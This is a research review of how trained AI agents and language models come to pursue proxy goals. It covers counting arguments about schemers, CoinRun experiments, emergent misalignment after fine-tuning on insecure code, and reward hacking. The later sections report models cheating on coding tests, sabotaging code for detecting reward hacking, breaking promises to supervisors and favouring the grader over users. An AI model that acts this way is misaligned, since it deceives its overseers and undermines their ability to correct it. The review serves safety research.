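The claim that more proxies than intended goals fit the data resembles an argument about schemers, which are AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to gain power. In the version set out by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, an AI that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still behave well during training. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that would earn a high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

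Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 gives wrong answers to most of the others, yet networks do learn to add. They are also able to represent the bad functions, since researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on anything else.

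Steven Byrnes and other commenters answered that the parody should count the programs or weight settings that produce functions, rather than the functions themselves. Suppose a network has 100 bits of settings. Memorizing the training answers takes 60 bits, and the other 40 can produce any behaviour on new problems, which gives 2<sup>40</sup> settings. A general rule that takes 30 bits leaves 70 that can have any value without affecting the output, which gives 2<sup>70</sup>. The general rule then has about a billion times as many settings as all the memorizing solutions together. Counted this way, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same, and both predict that networks generalize.

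Byrnes argues that this version still supports concern about scheming. If an AI is capable enough to scheme, any goal is compatible with good behaviour in training, so a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Because the argument assumes that capability, it has much less force for an agent like the one in the red-door mazes, whose goal shows directly in its actions, so training can correct it.

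Belrose and Pope also reject the idea of a general planner with a separate slot for its goal. They note that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that such a slot exists, but it concerns modules that engineers train separately. Llama's shared adder formed while the whole network trained together, so end-to-end training does not rule out reusable parts, though the adder does not show that such training produces a reusable planner.

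Even an explicit objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. In Belrose and Pope's example, a hospital system uses a language model to generate many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans, it would probably find one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. To predict what the system does, we need to know about the language model and the classifier as well as the objective.

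The count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is one third if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, one half if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and one quarter if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. Unless we know how the chord is generated, we have no reason to prefer one answer.

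A commenter replied that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space we might choose. The post's author answered that most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would not give it legs, but evolution produced legs easily because they were useful. We can learn little from counting possibilities until we know what the selection process favours. The author still accepts counting arguments as weak evidence, and gives them less weight the further they are from how developers train these systems.

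The red-door example has the same problem, because it treats "red" as one part and "door" as three. If the network instead represented doors with one part and built "red" from a hue and a brightness, doors would take 10 bits to describe and red things 20, and the prediction would reverse. Researchers therefore have to identify the parts by measuring the network, not by relying on what seems simple to them.

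### What experiments could distinguish

#### Brevity

If training settles on the goal with the shortest total description, an agent should switch from a proxy to the intended goal once describing the exceptions adds more length than the proxy saves. Researchers could test this by varying the number of parts that the intended goal needs. One group of agents would first learn to label doors, and another would learn to label tall, rectangular and hinged things separately. Both groups would then train in the same mazes, with different numbers of blue doors. The agents with a door concept should need fewer blue doors before they pursue doors in new mazes. With the invented numbers, these agents would switch after one blue door, and the others after five.

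This result would be consistent with an explanation based on brevity but would not establish it, because labelling doors also gives the network practice at recognizing them, and that head start in training could produce the same difference.

#### Speed

In the race model, the path that receives the most early training removes the error before other paths can grow. On this view, an agent should learn the goal whose parts are trained earliest or most often, even if another goal has a shorter description.

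The clearest test is to vary the order of training. Two groups of agents would see the same examples, but one would practise recognizing red things first and the other would start with doors. The total description length is the same for both groups, so if brevity determines the goal, they should end up with the same one, given enough training. If speed determines it, each group should keep the goal it could form first. Researchers could also introduce the blue doors early for some agents and late for others. If speed determines the goal, agents that see the blue doors late should tend to add exceptions to the proxy and keep pursuing red things in unfamiliar mazes.

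Varying how often the agents practise each part is less informative, because common parts can also take fewer bits to describe. An intended goal built from three common parts at 3 bits each would take 9 bits, while a proxy that uses a single rare part would take 10, so both accounts would favour the intended goal.

Hubinger and colleagues give another reason to expect proxies early in training. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given the parts that already exist, so parts that depend on few others tend to develop first. An agent that pursues a proxy has to know how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the intended goal, it may also have to know how the proxy relates to that goal. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect agents to become competent at proxies first and perhaps become better aligned later. Testing versions of the agent saved during training would show whether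 its alignment does improve.

A limit on running time is separate from speed of learning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing slow computation would make learned optimizers less likely, but would make any that did arise more likely to pursue proxies, because an agent pursuing a proxy doesn't have to work out what leads to the real objective. Researchers could test this by giving otherwise identical agents more layers or more passes through the same layers.

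#### Duplication

A network with separate mechanisms for different contexts could learn a different goal in each. Suppose the mazes have either stone or wooden walls, and three mazes of each kind separate doors from red things. With one shared goal, pursuing red things needs six exceptions and takes 40 bits to describe, while reaching doors takes 30, so the agent learns to reach doors. With a separate goal for each kind of wall, pursuing red things needs only three exceptions and takes 25 bits, which is less than the 30 for doors, so the agent keeps pursuing red things in both. A single goal of reaching doors would be much shorter than the two separate goals together, at 30 bits instead of 50, but a network that never compares the two contexts would not find it.

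An experiment should therefore put all the separating cases in one context and test the agent in the other. If the goal is shared, correcting it in stone mazes should also correct it in wooden ones. Researchers could then vary how closely the training data link the contexts, for example by including mazes with both kinds of wall. In the vocabulary experiment, networks kept separate mechanisms when ordinary text never mixed the vocabularies, so duplicated goals should be most common when training never mixes the contexts. If the goal is shared, a harmful change made in one context could also spread to the other. Something similar seems to happen in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour affects a model's conduct much more widely.

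In shard theory, unlike the other accounts, learned goals also depend on what the agent is representing when the reward arrives. Researchers could test this by keeping the mazes and rewards the same but showing half of the agents a bright red lamp at the moment of reward. If these agents later pursue red things more often than the others, the timing of reward matters as well as the available concepts.

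All these experiments need a check on the agent's ability. An agent that ignores a blue door may be pursuing red things, or it may not recognize a blue door as a door. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained to reach a coin ran to the right instead. This result is informative because the agents still played competently. Researchers should confirm that the agent can find doors in the new mazes before drawing conclusions about its goal.

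### Weak links in the argument

Researchers have no agreed way to measure the length of a goal inside a network. Counting a goal's parts requires a list of them, but different methods can find very different circuits for the same task. The learning coefficient measures the complexity of a whole solution, including how the agent sees and moves, so it doesn't give the goal a separate length. Belrose and Pope also point out that if we define short descriptions as those of likely outcomes, then "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use simplicity to predict what training will produce.

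Nobody has proved, either, that gradient descent minimizes the length of a goal or any other quantity that corresponds to program length. Belrose accepts that networks favour functions that are simple in some sense, but would be "shocked" if that had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The best theoretical results on simplicity are about Bayesian learners, and gradient descent can fail to find some very short rules.

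Existing parts could still matter even if gradient descent doesn't favor shorter solutions. An agent that has to combine three properties to recognize a door may get no benefit from learning only one or two of them, so no series of small improvements leads to the intended goal. An agent that already has a door concept avoids this problem. The two explanations make different predictions when the three-part goal is shorter overall but none of its parts helps without the others. A learner that minimizes length should eventually find that goal, while one that follows small improvements may keep the proxy and add exceptions to it.

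## Experiments on how trained goals and behaviour generalize

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many levels but always put the coin next to the wall at the right end. When they later moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

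### What the CoinRun agents learned

An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so it can get a moderate score without trying to reach the coin at all. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected it in 59.13% of levels with a randomly placed coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, because it ran past coins without seeking them out.

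Langosco and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to pursue the coin if its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. Those agents had never seen a coin near the start during training, so they must have learned something about the coin itself and not only where to look for it.

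The proxy was harder to remove in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese in progressively larger regions around the corner. These agents still relied partly on location unless the region was quite large.

These results broadly fit the bit count, since a proxy lasts longer when its failures are few or similar. But the researchers varied how many levels distinguished the two goals, not when the agent encountered those levels, so we can't tell from the results whether the proxy lasted because training favours short descriptions or because the agent learned it first.

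The CoinRun agents could also have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. To check this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time.

The same test showed that two parts of the agent had learned different things. The actor, which chooses the actions, had learned to move right. The critic, which estimates how much reward will follow, had learned to value the end wall. It gave high values to positions near the wall whether or not a coin was visible, and its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. We would expect the two parts to agree if they used the same stored goal, so training on a single task was evidently not enough to produce one.

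#### Does the behaviour have a goal?

An agent might seem to pursue a goal when it is only repeating a fixed set of reactions. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of its path, *τ*:

*p*<sub>goal</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(*τ* | *R*) · *η*(*R*)

*p*<sub>rule</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(*τ* | *d*) · *η*(*d*)

Here *R* is a possible goal, *d* is a possible rule for reacting to each situation, and *η* is the probability of each before we see the path. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and the first quantity is larger than the second.

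The researchers compared a goal explanation and a rule explanation of an agent's behaviour in a small grid by calculating a negative log probability for each, where lower is better. When an agent walked to the place where its target used to be, the goal explanation scored 14.1 and the rule explanation scored 30, so a goal explained the path much more economically. When an agent got stuck after the researchers moved its starting position, the scores were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured a rule. The method compares description lengths, like DreamCoder's objective, but it describes the agent's behaviour and not its internal parts. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

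### Which proxy wins

In another maze, the agent's target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, each of which shared one property with the original target. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, so it had generalized by colour rather than shape.

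Colour is available almost directly from the pixels, while recognizing a diagonal line requires combining several of them. The result therefore agrees with the prediction that agents learn goals they can express simply. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had measured how the network represented each property before making the prediction. Colour may also have been quicker to learn, which would favour the explanation based on learning speed.

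A game with keys and chests gives more support to speed. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test levels there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

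Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards. A path for key-seeking would then get more training early on. The mistake with the pictures also suggests that whatever detected keys in the maze also guided the agent when the same shape appeared elsewhere. Reusing a detector can therefore lead an agent to pursue a proxy goal in places where it makes no sense.

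#### From the corner to the cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) followed an agent through training instead of testing only the finished network. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the mazes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent went through three phases:

1. It moved up and left with equal probability.
2. It headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese on the way if it could.
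3. It went directly to the cheese.

The agent's regret (how far its reward falls short of the best possible) dropped in steps, while its estimated learning coefficient (the measure of complexity from singular learning theory) rose in steps.

A small calculation shows why a learner might change its goal in this order. Suppose that heading for the corner has 0.01 more regret per maze than heading for the cheese, but is simpler, with a learning coefficient 5 lower. Suppose also that regret replaces the loss in the formula *F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* ln *n*, and that the learner favours the goal with the lower *F*. After 1,000 mazes, the extra regret adds 10 to *F* for the corner and the lower coefficient subtracts 5 × ln 1,000, or about 35, so the learner favours the corner. After 10,000 mazes, the extra regret adds 100 and the lower coefficient subtracts only about 46, so the learner favours the cheese.

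Most of the training mazes separated the two goals from the beginning, so a lack of evidence against the proxy does not explain why the agent learned it first. Hubinger and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies early and perhaps improve later, as this agent did. But moving up and left requires no information about the cheese, so it is easier to learn as well as simpler.

### Narrow training with broad effects

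Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated contexts. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of non-coding questions. Some answers recommended dangerous actions, and others argued that AI should dominate people.

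According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in control experiments where Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which also required a context in which writing that code amounted to harming the user.

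The bit count may explain why the harmful behaviour would spread beyond code. If naming each part takes 10 bits, the rule "harm the user" might take 10, while "harm the user when writing code" would take 20 because it also names the context. All the training examples involve code, so the extra condition would make the rule longer without fitting them any better.

The race between paths gives a similar prediction. With one task, a path that starts at strength 0.1 reaches 0.5 in about a third of the time it takes a path that starts at 0.001. So if the model already has a general way of producing harmful text, fine-tuning may strengthen it before anything specific to code can develop.

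#### General and narrow solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested these ideas in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which also made the models misaligned on other subjects. They were able to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects.

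The researchers then compared the two solutions. The general one was more efficient, because it fitted the training examples better for the same size of change to the weights. It was also more stable, because random changes to the weights damaged its performance less. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model, it moved back towards the general solution.

The efficiency result supports the simplicity account, and the stability result is what we would expect of a solution that occupies a larger region of weight space. The drift back is weaker evidence. In the race model, separate mechanisms persist once they remove all the error, but the narrow solution still had more error than the general one. Ordinary gradient descent could therefore have caused the drift without any preference for simplicity.

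#### Selecting a part that already exists

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) examined whether fine-tuning builds a new mechanism for misaligned behaviour or uses one the model already contains. The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into a large set of features. Several features had become more active after fine-tuning. The one with the greatest influence also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature.

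Adding the feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

This is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning selected an existing part, because the feature was present beforehand and could already cause the behaviour when researchers intervened on the original model. In related experiments, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a direction of activity taken from one misaligned model could suppress misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data. This resembles the transfer test, although it compares separately fine-tuned copies of one model, not several tasks within a single network.

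The fine-tuning might also weaken whatever normally suppresses harmful answers. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding safety alignment, which would mean removing a shared restraint rather than selecting a harmful persona. Both could happen together, and in either case one change would affect many contexts because the model already used the altered part in them.

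### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

Betley and colleagues chose their harmful examples deliberately. Researchers at Anthropic studied a less artificial cause, reward hacking, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a test program report success without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew to be exploitable.

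As the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned in tests unrelated to cheating on code. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but some misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. If a single goal had produced the behaviour in both settings, the training should have changed it in both. The result suggests that the behaviour depended partly on separate mechanisms, or that the training taught the model to recognize chat and behave differently there. More varied safety training worked better, which fits the prediction that correcting a duplicated behaviour requires examples from each context.

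The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its misalignment in other settings fell by 75–90%. As with the insecure code for teaching, an action had broader effects when it implied bad intentions than when the instructions allowed it.

Inoculation is only a partial solution. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculation still led to undesirable generalization.

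### What a model expects its grader to reward

A model may cheat because it has learned many separate tricks, such as always skipping difficult tests. It may instead cheat by working out what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training, rewards and then doing that. It can use this second strategy in many tasks and adapt its behaviour to each one.

Højmark and colleagues call the general strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. They therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents about what different authorities prefer. In one set, for example, the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users preferred explicit loops. The other set reversed the preferences. The measure of reward-seeking was

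gap = rate(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the opposite) − rate(users prefer *f*, grader prefers the opposite)

where *f* is a feature such as list comprehensions and each rate is how often it appears in the model's code. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 1, one that always followed users would have a gap of −1, and one that ignored both would have a gap of 0.

The documents need to contrast the authorities, because when Højmark and colleagues described only one authority's preference, models often inferred that the others agreed. A model told that a European law favoured list comprehensions might conclude that OpenAI's leadership wanted them too. The documents described what the authorities rewarded but not how AI models responded, so the models could not copy an example of compliance.

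#### Changes during the training of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They tested three features of coding style in 14 sets of tasks. On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

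They also tested a choice with more serious consequences. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
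| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference to the grader. The late version was honest mainly when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty. It behaved similarly in a task that pressured it to falsify a report.

This is a behavioural form of the single-change test. One change in what the model had learned about the grader altered its behaviour in several tasks, as we would expect if the model used the same information about the grader in all of them. The report-falsifying task is more informative than the promise task, which resembled situations described in the documents.

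#### Other explanations

Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for why later versions follow the grader more, and found that none adequately accounted for the change. If the cause were that later versions absorb documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them, the gaps between the other authorities should also have grown, but those gaps stayed comparatively flat.

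The increase was strong in short Python problems and in the promise task, but smaller and less certain in ordinary programming exercises and in coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. Models sometimes failed to recall the documents in these settings. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the two sets is therefore more informative than either set's rate alone.

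To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known authority. On short Python problems, the method identified the correct authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did not show that the copy trained to please users favoured them over the grader. This may be due to the copy's training rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and training had affected this copy least.

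OpenAI's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also reports tests on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit scoring flaws. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise is consistent with Redwood's judgement that Kimi K2.5 had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

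The increase during reinforcement learning may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. The models and their training differ, so this does not overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always makes a model more responsive to its grader.

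None of these behavioural tests locates a shared mechanism, but Højmark and colleagues cite a result that comes closer. Anthropic found internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that represented the grader, and steering against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The activity therefore has a causal role, though this doesn't show that every task uses the same representation.

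### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more common even if the reward does not depend on it. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad, and a polite opening appears in 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. If training kept only the good answers, politeness would rise from 50% to 60%. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this effect:

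change in the average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the trait tends to appear in high-reward answers. In the example, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, which gives an increase of 0.1.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined how traits correlated with rewarded behaviour change during training, first in a small simulated learner and then in small language models. In the simulation, the reward depended on the quality of an action, and a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the change followed the Price equation. A trait that no action displayed could not change. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore selects among behaviours the model already produces, much as fine-tuning seems to select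 features the model already has.

The result also weakens the inference that reasoning about the grader helps a model earn rewards whenever such reasoning becomes more frequent during training. It may become more frequent only because it tends to appear alongside something else that earns rewards. Højmark and colleagues used a better test. They changed the model's information about the grader, which shows whether that information affects what the model does.

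*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking should take over. If *p* is the probability that a model reasons about how to earn reward on a given attempt, its expected reward is

*p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *l*

where *s* is the average reward when it reasons this way and *l* is the average when it relies on skills specific to the task. If *s* is larger than *l*, training increases *p*. But the local skills also improve, and if they catch up first, reward-seeking can remain rare.

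Varied training may favour general strategies, such as reward-seeking, over local skills. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. In a single environment, all 10,000 can reinforce both a local skill and a general strategy. Across 100 environments, each local skill gets only 100 attempts, while the general strategy can still benefit from all 10,000. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

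Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it in several reinforcement learning set-ups. They aim to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

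#### Comparison with a library learner

A library learner also favours parts that work in many tasks. The function for *n* × (*n* + 1) was not worth storing for a single use, but it would save 295 symbols over 100 uses. A more varied set of tasks can therefore make a general function worth storing, even if no single task would justify it.

The causes differ, however. DreamCoder compares its solutions and adds a function because the function shortens them. In reinforcement learning, a general strategy gains an advantage because it gets practice in many environments, which is closer to the race between shared and private paths. This advantage depends on practice in one environment carrying over to others. If a network learned a separate version of reward-seeking for each environment, as Howe and Wingate's models did for each vocabulary, each version would get as little practice as a local skill.

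Arithmetic, checking one's work and splitting a problem into steps are general strategies that help in many environments, and practice with composing string functions improved a model's performance on number puzzles. A model needs these skills even if it can predict what its grader will reward. For example, if the grader rewards a sorted list, the model still has to sort it. Varied training gives us reason to expect that a model will learn general parts, but we can't tell from this whether pursuing the grader's approval will be one of them.

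Variety could favour reward-seeking even though it corrected the proxy in CoinRun, because different things vary in the two cases. In CoinRun, moving the coin away from the right-hand wall means that an agent that runs right loses reward. But if the grader approves of the intended answer in every coding task, adding more tasks does not separate the developer's intention from the grader's judgement. A model that seeks the grader's approval then earns full reward in every environment, and extra variety only gives it more practice. To correct the proxy, the training data would have to include cases where pleasing the grader and doing what the developer intends lead to different rewards.

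### Broad changes without a shared goal

The main objection to treating these experiments as evidence about goals is that a model's behaviour can change widely for simpler reasons. People who hide flaws in code they give to others are more likely to express malice elsewhere, and a language model learns such correlations from its training text. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model may be predicting what a malicious author would write next. That would explain its hostile answers to unrelated questions even if it had no goal.

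The OpenAI study fits this explanation well. The most influential feature it found responds to a kind of character in text, which is different from a goal. The misaligned answers also serve no obvious common purpose. They include recommending a dangerous dose of medicine and praising a dictator. The correlation is compatible with reuse in general, because learning it may have produced the shared persona feature. But it makes emergent misalignment better evidence for a reusable manner of behaving than for a reusable goal.

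A shared output style is a more limited alternative explanation for the misalignment that follows training on flawed code. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when a question asked for an answer in a format similar to code, so the effect depends partly on surface resemblance to the training data. Style cannot explain the whole effect, because models did not become misaligned when the training requests asked for the same flawed code for educational purposes.

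It is easier to distinguish a goal from a style when the same goal requires different actions in different situations. The CoinRun agents crossed levels they had never seen and passed through a wall that had previously stopped them, but "move right" is simple enough to be a habit. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when the researchers reversed what the grader preferred, which a fixed style cannot explain. Its answers depended on information about what would earn approval, and that is closer to pursuing a goal. However, the model could still have a separate link between that information and its actions for each task.

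To test whether coding and honesty tasks share a mechanism, researchers could find the model's internal activity that represents the grader's preference in a coding task and copy it into a task about honesty. If the mechanism is shared, copying activity that represents "the grader rewards finishing the task" should make the model break more promises. Copying should have little effect if the preference concerns only quotation marks, or if the activity comes from a task with the same style of answer but no grader.
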